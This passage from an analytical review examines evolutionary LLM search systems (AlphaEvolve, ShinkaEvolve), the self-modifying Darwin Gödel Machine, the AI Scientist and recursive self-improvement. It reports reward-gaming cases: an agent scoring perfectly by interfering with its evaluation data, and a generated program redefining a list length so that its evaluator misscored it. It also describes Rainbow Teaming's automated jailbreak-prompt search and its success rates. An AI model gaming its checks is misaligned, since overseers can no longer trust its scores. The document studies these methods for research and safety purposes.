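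To test whether breakthroughs were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points at which a run had reached a new best score and gave a model each prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always worked, though their text almost never matched the original, and they reached a median of 76 percent of the original's score. The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible from the prompt, but this goes too far, because the 76 percent is a share of the whole score and not of the improvement. If a parent scored 0.90 and the breakthrough 0.92, a replay at 76 percent would score 0.70, far below the parent. Many breakthroughs may have been lucky draws, which any method that samples often and keeps the best result would also catch.

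### The tuning ceiling

A program combines a design with a set of numbers, such as step sizes or the number of restarts. Pelleriti and colleagues write this as $p = s(\theta)$, where $s$ is the design and $\theta$ the numbers. The tuning ceiling of a design $s_0$ is the best score it can reach when only the numbers change:

$$f^{*}_{\text{BO}}(s_0) = \max_{\theta} f(s_0(\theta)).$$

The tuning gap is the run's final best score minus this ceiling:

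$$\Delta(s_0) = f^{*}_{\text{evo}} - f^{*}_{\text{BO}}(s_0).$$

In an example with invented scores, a program at iteration 40 arranges points in a triangle and scores 0.70. It moves points at random and accepts fewer bad moves over time, at a rate set by a number in the code. By iteration 100, the best program in the run scores 0.80. Someone then tunes that rate and a few other numbers in the iteration-40 program without changing its design. If the best tuned score is 0.82, the gap (0.80 minus the tuned score) is −0.02, and tuning could have achieved everything the last 60 iterations did. If the best tuned score is 0.73, the gap is 0.07, and that part of the gain required a different design.

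To estimate the ceiling, the researchers asked a language model to list up to eight adjustable numbers and sensible ranges for them. They then tested 24 combinations, 8 at random and 16 chosen by Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying. This improved 22 of the 36 programs they tried. After tuning, 13 of 15 intermediate programs matched or beat the final best score of their own run. In the most extreme case, the run's best score was 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886. Tuning needed one language model call, compared with 134 in the median run.

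This is strong evidence that the later part of a mathematical run is often an inefficient way to adjust numbers. It is weaker evidence about the earlier part, because the search produced the programs that the researchers tuned. The comparison also slightly disadvantages evolution, since the final programs didn't get 24 extra tests and might have improved too. On the other hand, 24 tests may miss the best settings, so the true ceilings could be higher and the gaps smaller.

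### When the score misleads the search

A search can also improve results only on its own evaluator. In the contest tasks, the frameworks saw results from public tests, while AtCoder ranks programs on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private tests and found nine in which the public score had risen and the private score had fallen. They write that two of the four frameworks overfitted in this way on at least 30 percent of the problems, but by their own counts three did: EvoX (three of eight runs), OpenEvolve (three of nine) and ShinkaEvolve (two of six). GEPA overfitted in one of seven.

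Most of these losses were small, some only one or three points on AtCoder's rating scale, but three exceeded 200 points. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. A single run's public score is therefore a poor guide to which framework is better.

Random variation in the scores causes a similar problem. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used their system to design scaffolds, fixed sequences of model calls, for questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They reported that these scaffolds significantly outperformed majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. Gideoni and colleagues tested scaffolds found by ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system and plain sampling on the next year's questions, and majority voting beat them all. The searches had scored each scaffold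 on too few questions, so they tended to pick ones that had scored well by luck. Better evaluation helped more here than a more elaborate search. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds more often before choosing, plain sampling found one about as good as majority voting with ten answers.

### Simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple procedures with evolutionary systems in four areas. The first samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, each time showing the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs.

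Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine mathematical problems, and the procedure with rounds did so on six. All three methods used the same family of models and the same $20 budget. On ten contest problems with 50 programs each, both procedures beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, the procedure with rounds beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Showing the model earlier attempts therefore helped on some tasks, even without an archive or selection by score.

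The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because of the cost, so differences on single problems may be chance. The kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, is a clear exception to the pattern. In 11 dimensions, both simple procedures reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, but AlphaEvolve had reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its lead isn't necessarily due to its archive. But the result shows that $20 of plain sampling can't replace everything AlphaEvolve does.

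Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) later made a similar comparison with larger budgets in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They built agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their most elaborate agent combined an evolutionary archive inspired by AlphaEvolve with AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent ran as independent copies, with no archive and only Lean's error messages as feedback. It then solved the same nine problems, although it cost more on the harder ones.

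That result is stronger evidence than it appears, because the comparison favoured the elaborate agent. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the agents only on the nine problems that the elaborate agent had already solved, so they could not have found any problem that only the basic agent can solve. The elaborate agent does cost less on hard problems, but AlphaProof may account for part of that advantage.

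A capable model isn't always enough either. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a ShinkaEvolve run in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve a proven bound on a constant from complex analysis. After 100 generations, none of the 103 programs had improved on the starting bound of 0.3554. The evaluator accepted 88 of them at exactly that value, because the model had made cosmetic changes and never tried a different proof. The search therefore had no better program to select. This was a single run with the model's tools switched off, so it doesn't show how common this failure is.

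### Evidence in favour of evolution

Ablations by the developers of evolutionary systems are more favourable. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time on two problems, faster matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The full system did better than every reduced version, including one that used only a small language model and one without evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. This suggests that the model and the evolutionary loop both mattered. But the version without evolution also kept the model from seeing its earlier successes, so the ablation can't separate the benefit of an archive from the benefit of showing the model some earlier programs, which the simple procedure with rounds also does.

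*CodeEvolve* reports more informative ablations on circle packing. With 26 circles, a basic evolutionary version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system's result. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published score. It did so when the model was shown two or three other programs, but not when it was shown only a program's ancestors. This agrees with the success of the random handful and suggests that much of an archive's value comes from supplying varied examples.

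The CodeEvolve paper also compares its framework with two rivals, giving each the same small open model (Qwen3-Coder-30B), the same budget, and three runs per problem. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems. Scores differed widely on the 26-circle problem, where higher is better.

| Framework | Mean of three runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.476 | 2.616 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.550 | 2.625 |
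| CodeEvolve | 2.636 | 2.636 |

Search design mattered here, but ShinkaEvolve reached 2.636 on the same problem in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, which used Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 models. A better model may make up for a weaker search, although the two studies also used different prompts and budgets. Developers also probably know how to set up their own framework better than rival ones.

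Lange and colleagues emphasise the efficiency of ShinkaEvolve, which beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after trying about 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. ShinkaEvolve discards near-copies of existing programs, shifts work to whichever language model has recently produced the largest improvements, and can favour parents with few offspring. It does this by multiplying a program's selection weight by $1/(1+N)$, where $N$ is its number of offspring, so a program with three offspring gets a quarter of the weight of an equally good one with none.

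ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve did not have the same budget or prompt in the comparison. The expert hints in ShinkaEvolve's default prompt include the best known result, advice to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation routine, SLSQP. The winning program uses both that placement and SLSQP, so some of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency probably comes from the hints.

*GEPA* (2025) compares evolution with training the model. Its method improves a model's instructions by having a language model reflect in words on its attempts. Across six tasks, it outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6 percent on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, a substantial saving for anyone adapting a model to a narrow job. But the main comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from evolutionary selection and how much from written reflection, which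 relies on the model's ability to diagnose its own mistakes.

### The work people do

None of these ablations removes the people who set up the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the most detailed account of their work. Google DeepMind's in-house experts spent months steering AlphaEvolve and learned, for example, not to ask directly for an arrangement of spheres in the kissing-number problem. AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a search program with a time limit and let it improve the arrangement and the program together. Google later built such lessons into an assistant that helps new users set up their experiments.

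Even with that assistant, 11 outside mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 210 each. They usually ran more than one experiment per problem, and often stopped a run to fix its setup. One of them wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in higher dimensions) as possible. A score that counted only the cuts didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so a member of Google's team suggested also penalising each uncut edge. Another user found that AlphaEvolve had produced a program that redefined the length of a list, which made the evaluator score it wrongly. Such loopholes were common, and closing them took a lot of effort.

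Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours to set up an average problem, probably because they had this kind of experience. They also found that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck. This evidence is mostly descriptive, because hardly anyone has run the same search with and without an expert's formulation. In the best controlled example, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote an inequality by hand, and the new formulation helped far more than any choice of search method.

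Knowledge from outside the model can make a similar difference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, used OpenEvolve to improve a program that predicts the properties of molecules. In 100 iterations the score rose only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program appeared in the first generation. Their own system, which also searches the scientific literature and debugs its code, reached 0.815. The gain can't all be attributed to the literature search, because the system also added debugging, but the early plateau suggests that the model was no longer proposing useful changes.

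### Consequences for capability spillover

In these studies, a simpler procedure often did about as well as the evolutionary search. Where it did worse, the loss was often in cost or speed, although on a few problems only the full system reached the best result. The language model seems to produce most of the gains. If so, evolutionary search benefits more from better models than it contributes to improving them. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specialised systems to simple loops as models become more capable, which would further reduce the archive's share of the gains. Repeated sampling from the same model might also have achieved much of the 1 percent reduction in Gemini's training time that Google reported.

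An archive may well be worth more in production than in these tests. Most of the test problems take little computing time to evaluate, so an inefficient search wastes little. AlphaEvolve, however, can spend around 100 hours of computing time on one candidate. If the factor of two in the *CodeEvolve* ablation carried over to problems like that, the search would need half as many candidates and save a great deal.

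Nobody outside the companies can check whether the archive improves results in their own systems. Pelleriti and colleagues studied open frameworks for 100 iterations per run, whereas AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples, and an archive may need longer runs before its stored programs help. Their comparison of tuned programs with final scores covers only mathematical tasks. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets and cite the Erdős results in support, but those results concern proofs rather than production code. Google could test this most directly by repeating the Gemini kernel search with the same model and evaluator but no archive, though it has not published such a test.

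## Tests of automated research systems and self-modifying agents

AlphaEvolve and similar systems improve one piece of code at a time, and people decide which piece. Two other systems are meant to automate more of AI research. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and the AI Scientist generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Overlapping teams at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built them, and Jeff Clune, who co-created MAP-Elites, helped lead both projects. If open-ended methods can speed up AI research as a whole, the effect should show up in systems like these.

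### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about practical software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. The search starts with one simple agent, a language model that can run commands and can view or overwrite files. It then repeats these steps:

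1. The algorithm picks parents from its archive, preferring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets a larger set, and the strongest agents get the largest.
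5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agent's "own code" means the prompts, tools and workflow around the language model. The model itself doesn't change during the search.

If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

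An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After nine offspring its weight falls to 0.05, close to the 0.047 given to an agent that solves 20 percent and has no offspring. The algorithm therefore returns to weak agents once it has explored the strong ones. ShinkaEvolve can use the same offspring penalty.

Zhang and colleagues call that factor a novelty bonus, but it counts an agent's offspring and doesn't measure how the agent differs from the others. The archive has no grid of features either. The system uses the idea of stepping stones from quality-diversity research without an explicit measure of diversity. The benchmark and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed, so the search is only partly open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition.

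After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, up from 20.0 percent. A separate search on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the full set isn't harder. The best of 80 agents on a small test probably scored highest partly by luck.

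The search found sensible improvements, such as letting agents view selected lines and replace short passages instead of whole files, and having a model choose the best of several attempts. But Zhang and colleagues had deliberately started with a very basic agent. The final SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best verified open-source human-designed agent, and worse than the leading closed ones. The search mostly automated work that human engineers had already done.

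SWE-bench Verified is now much less trusted. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026. These faults cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the improvement, because the agents before and after the search used the same language model, though better tools might have helped it reproduce solutions it had memorised. The score also roughly doubled on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues considered less likely to be in the training data.

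### Removing the archive and the self-modification

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without the archive. They tried a version without self-modification, in which the original agent makes all the changes, and a greedy version that always builds on the best agent so far.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
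| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated almost all of the gain, but this comparison overstates the archive's value because the version without it always modifies its latest working agent, however bad that agent is. The greedy search returns to an earlier version after a bad change, as an engineer normally would, and it achieved about two thirds of the full gain on both benchmarks. The remaining third, about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, is a better estimate of the benefit of continuing to develop weaker agents. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent also suggests that this helps, since it includes two agents that scored lower than their parents.

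Self-modification contributed about as much, 11 points on SWE-bench and ten on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, 51.3 percent of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made all the changes. The improved agents were therefore better at producing further agents, which is a small, measured example of AI improving its own development process.

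These margins are less certain than they look. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave a mean of 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so that result is fairly stable, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for the reduced versions. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Part of this difference may arise because stronger agents get more tests, but the cheaper searches might still have narrowed the gap with the same budget. The experiments also lack the baseline that did well against ShinkaEvolve, which here would mean asking the model for many complete agents and keeping the best.

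The improvements carried over to other language models unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent and the starting agent scored 19.0 percent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 36.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6 percent for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of general improvements, but the Polyglot gain of about one point suggests that many of that agent's changes made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini. The researchers acknowledge that newer models have allowed simpler agent designs on current coding benchmarks, so a company's next model could make some evolved tools unnecessary.

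In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they stopped language models from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by interfering with the information that the evaluation relied on. Another reached 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the evaluation. Gaming was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them. The archive preserves every agent's ancestry and changes, which helped people find out what had happened.

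Several later systems build on this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it, guides the search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, because an agent that scores poorly may have excellent descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive and lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates their successors, including for tasks other than coding. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the weakest of the top five agents from a newer system, GEA, scored 58.3 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine. The design has clearly influenced other researchers' agent software, but this does not establish whether any of that software helps to train a frontier model.

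### The AI Scientist

The Darwin Gödel Machine scores every agent on a test suite. Research rarely comes with one, so the AI Scientist has to rely much more on a language model's judgement.

Version 1 of the AI Scientist, from 2024, needed people to write a code template for each topic, and it then modified that template in a single sequence of experiments. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent evaluation, examined the papers the system wrote about seven completed experiments. Half of the papers cited five sources or fewer, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. One paper claimed to have made an algorithm more energy-efficient, although training time had fallen only from 116 to 115 seconds and memory use had risen. The evaluation compared the output to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment.

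Version 2 dropped the templates and replaced the single sequence with a branching tree of experiments. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe the process:

1. A language model proposes ideas and searches the literature to check whether they are new.
2. It writes and runs code for several initial experiments, and marks those that crash or produce faulty plots.
3. It chooses which experiments to continue. Sometimes it repairs a faulty one, and otherwise it develops the one it judges most promising.
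4. The best experiment becomes the starting point for the next stage. The stages are a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations.
5. The system writes the paper, and a model that can read images checks the figures.

Yamada and colleagues name research on open-endedness, including the MAP-Elites paper, as one inspiration for the tree. They also drew on AIDE, the system for machine-learning competitions that Gideoni and colleagues used as a baseline. Version 2 resembles AIDE more than MAP-Elites, because it favours the most promising branch and passes one experiment to the next stage, rather than keeping a collection for its variety. The version published in *Nature* in March 2026 does begin by growing an archive of research directions. But in UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune says further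 research could create an open-ended process in which each discovery builds on the system's earlier ones.

The best-known result is a peer-review test. With the organisers' agreement, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by version 2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in roughly the top 45 percent and above the acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The reviewers rejected the other two.

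No person edited the papers, but people picked three of about 40 ideas the system had generated, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set of runs. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. The standard for acceptance was also fairly low. Workshops typically accept 60 to 80 percent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 percent at the main conferences.

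The successful paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways had not worked. Yamada and colleagues found in the code that about 57 percent of the test data also appeared in the training data, which could seriously undermine the results. They judged that none of the three papers met the standard of a main conference. In *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a rival system, an automated reviewer accepted none of 15 papers by version 2. Reviews from a rival's automated reviewer are weak evidence by themselves, but the low marks for soundness and higher marks for clarity match what the human readers found.

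None of this isolates the effect of the tree search, because the team submitted no papers written by version 1 for comparison. The language model may matter more. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, the *Nature* paper found that paper quality rises with the capability of the underlying model.

### Tests with unpublished research questions

Peer review is an unreliable measure even of human work. When NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used a different test, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked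 one or more of the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model, and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, start helper agents and request reviews from AI tools.

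Both agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a one-day extension and a request for clearer writing. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, but thought the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

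The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent tested its most ambitious idea first, dropped it after a small and unconvincing experiment, and moved on to something narrower. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision, yet they added caveats rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding system and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

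Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The papers were poor enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome. It is less clear how well the result applies to newer models, or to the more routine work that makes up much of AI development.

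The failures look like the problem that archives are meant to solve. An archive would have kept the abandoned ideas and given the agent a reason to return to them. It is unknown whether this would have helped, because an archive also needs an evaluator that can tell a promising idea from a poor one. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they saw only bad papers, so Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether the reviewers recognised quality or simply rejected everything.

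The same team also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the agent's instructions and tools using records of failed trial runs. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems. That task resembles one round of the Darwin Gödel Machine without the benchmark, which suggests that much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's success comes from coding tasks being easy to score.

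### Structured reasoning or repeated sampling

Agents already do well on tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents have beaten human experts, including one on training small language models faster and one in automated alignment research. Some of these projects use only a loop that keeps a change if the score improves, which is close to the greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

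Benchmarks can exaggerate such abilities. Goldie and colleagues point out that existing test suites usually evaluate an algorithm on the same datasets the agent used to develop it. Their own tests used new datasets for the final evaluation, and the algorithms often did worse. They also note that agents given a complete program to start from can resort to adjusting its numerical settings, as Pelleriti and colleagues found in evolutionary searches.

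In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested whether an agent benefits from following the scientific method. The agent had to write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before changing its code, then compare the prediction with the result. When progress stopped, a second agent suggested a new way to look at the problem. The system wrote a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. The program scored 0.842 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.803 for a widely used tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

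In a preregistered test, Smith then compared ten variants of the loop with repeated one-shot sampling from the same model. Seven did not beat sampling. The full framework did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The best variant received only the problem, the required format and its own last attempt.

Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what the model already knows, and that AlphaEvolve's designers were therefore right to rely on populations of programs and an external evaluator. His ablation supports using an evaluator more clearly than using a population, because the winning variant was given only one earlier attempt. The study has one author and covers one scientific problem. Still, its results are consistent with the conclusion of Gideoni and colleagues that a strong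 model and a reliable score can achieve a lot without an elaborate search.

### The laboratories' own figures

Frontier developers report much faster progress. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, as measured by its new R&D Automation Index. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

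These claims are consistent with the rejections in the shadow evaluations. A model can lead a large share of a company's work if most of that work is engineering with a clear goal, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were good at engineering. OpenAI's definition explicitly covers well-defined tasks. Outsiders can't check either figure. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers weeks of work on training a smaller model, but omitted this from the 81-page technical document released with the model.

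Neither figure is evidence for open-ended methods. Anthropic's index measures how much of the work the model leads, and OpenAI's milestone depends on how long the task would take a person. These measures don't distinguish between using an archive, an evolutionary search or one long session as an ordinary coding agent.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better AI can speed up AI research, which leads to better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this process as a network of feedback loops. The strength of a loop depends on the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent.

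In a simple loop with invented numbers, suppose that a 1 percent better AI makes research 0.5 percent more productive, and that 1 percent more productive research makes the next AI 0.8 percent better. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An initial improvement of 1 percent then leads to a further 0.4 percent, then 0.16 percent, and so on. If $\varepsilon$ is the product and is less than 1, the total is

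$$1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which here is about 1.67 percent. The feedback adds to the original improvement but then dies out. If the product were 1 or more, the series would keep growing without limit.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter across the economy. A system could improve quickly in narrow capabilities without improving much in broad ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains are narrow, since they are higher scores on two coding benchmarks.

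Its loop is also incomplete. Better agents produced better agents, but the language model stayed the same, and its abilities limit how far the search can go. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could also rewrite the code that trains the model, which they left out because it would take too much computing. AlphaEvolve has come closer to a complete loop, because it runs on Gemini and reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

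That figure can't be put directly into the model of Cunningham and colleagues, because it gives the size of one saving. The model needs an elasticity, which describes how much larger the saving becomes when Gemini improves. To measure that elasticity, Google would have to run the same search with two generations of Gemini, starting from the same code, and compare how much training time each search saved. Repeating both searches without the archive would show how much of the feedback came from evolutionary search and how much from the better model.

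## Measured contributions to safety work

Safety testers usually want to find many different failures, because fixing only the worst one leaves the others in place. Quality-diversity search produces a varied set of results, so it should be better suited to red teaming than to speeding up a kernel, where only the fastest version matters.

### Finding failures in trained agents

Unsupervised environment design looks for situations in which an agent does much worse than it could, and developers can use the same search to test an agent after training. Samvelyan did this with TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. His method, MADRID, sorts game situations into 160 cells by ball position and keeps a separate grid for each of several reference players, which are other trained agents. It repeatedly makes a small change to a stored situation and keeps the new version if TiZero's regret relative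 to the reference player is higher.

As in training, selecting by regret leaves out situations that no agent could handle, so better training could probably fix the weaknesses that remain. One weakness MADRID found involves the offside rule.

Samvelyan also used regret during training, in a curriculum called MAESTRO. It chooses the opponent and environment together, because an opponent that is dangerous on only one racetrack looks harmless when its results are averaged across tracks. He reports that MAESTRO made agents more robust in a laser-tag game and a racing game. All of these results are for game-playing agents and were reported by the methods' own developer. The work influenced language models mainly through the idea of an archive of failures, which the last part of his thesis applies to prompts.

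### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stores test prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. In each round, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a different cell, and the model under test answers the new prompt. A language model acting as judge then decides whether this answer is more unsafe than the answer to the prompt already in that cell.

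MAP-Elites makes a changed copy and then measures which cell it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first so that it can concentrate on cells with weak prompts. Its judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, because a search can exploit flaws in a scorer, and a fixed scale can't rank two prompts that both get the top score.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the archived prompts worked against the smaller chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98 percent worked against two other open models. Because these prompts survived a long selection process, the rates don't estimate how often an ordinary malicious request would succeed.

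The archive improved results somewhat. Samvelyan and colleagues' full method beat both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that only revised prompts within their own cells. Their clearest figures come from a harmless application, a search for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. The full method filled 97 percent of the cells with an average quality of 0.91, while writing from scratch filled 90 percent with an average of 0.79. Plain generation achieved most of the result, as in evolutionary code search.

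A team that tracks only the success rate can also end up preferring a less useful archive, because the rate doesn't measure variety. The method normally discards a new prompt that is too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the archive filled with near-copies, and a standard measure of overlap between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

The choice of judge affects the results even more. On a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR, which refines prompts for one behaviour at a time. Both methods used the same language model to write prompts. According to the classifier Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the behaviours and PAIR 11. According to the benchmark's own classifier, the counts were 7 and 1. Rainbow Teaming elicited more behaviours by both measures,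 but these results don't establish how vulnerable the model was. In a cybersecurity test, an automatic evaluator counted every archived prompt as a success, while human experts accepted 80 to 94 percent.

### Training on the attacks

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether training on the prompts could make a model safer. They generated 15 archives of prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, then fine-tuned the model on the 1,200 prompts from 12 archives, each paired with a safe refusal. They kept the other 300 for testing.

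| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success rate after a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Success rate of PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The drop to 0.3 percent overstates the improvement, because the held-out prompts came from searches against the old model and so target the same weaknesses as the training prompts. A new search against the fine-tuned model reached 39 percent, which is a better estimate of how the model would hold up against an attacker who adapts. That is still a large improvement for 1,200 examples, and the model lost little general ability. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of attack and fine-tuning to help more, but they ran only one.

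The experiment compares the fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning. Refusal training on almost any set of attacks might have produced part of the gain. Fine-tuning another copy on 1,200 prompts from PAIR, or from the version without an archive, would have shown how much the variety of the prompts contributed.

The strongest evidence that a quality-diversity method has influenced the safety of a widely used model family is Samvelyan's report, in his thesis, that Rainbow Teaming was used on Llama 3. But the published search succeeded about as often against Llama 3-Instruct 8B as against Llama 2. If Meta trained that model on Rainbow Teaming prompts, the training didn't protect it against a new search. Meta may instead have used the method on other versions, or mainly for evaluation.

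### Successors and a simpler baseline

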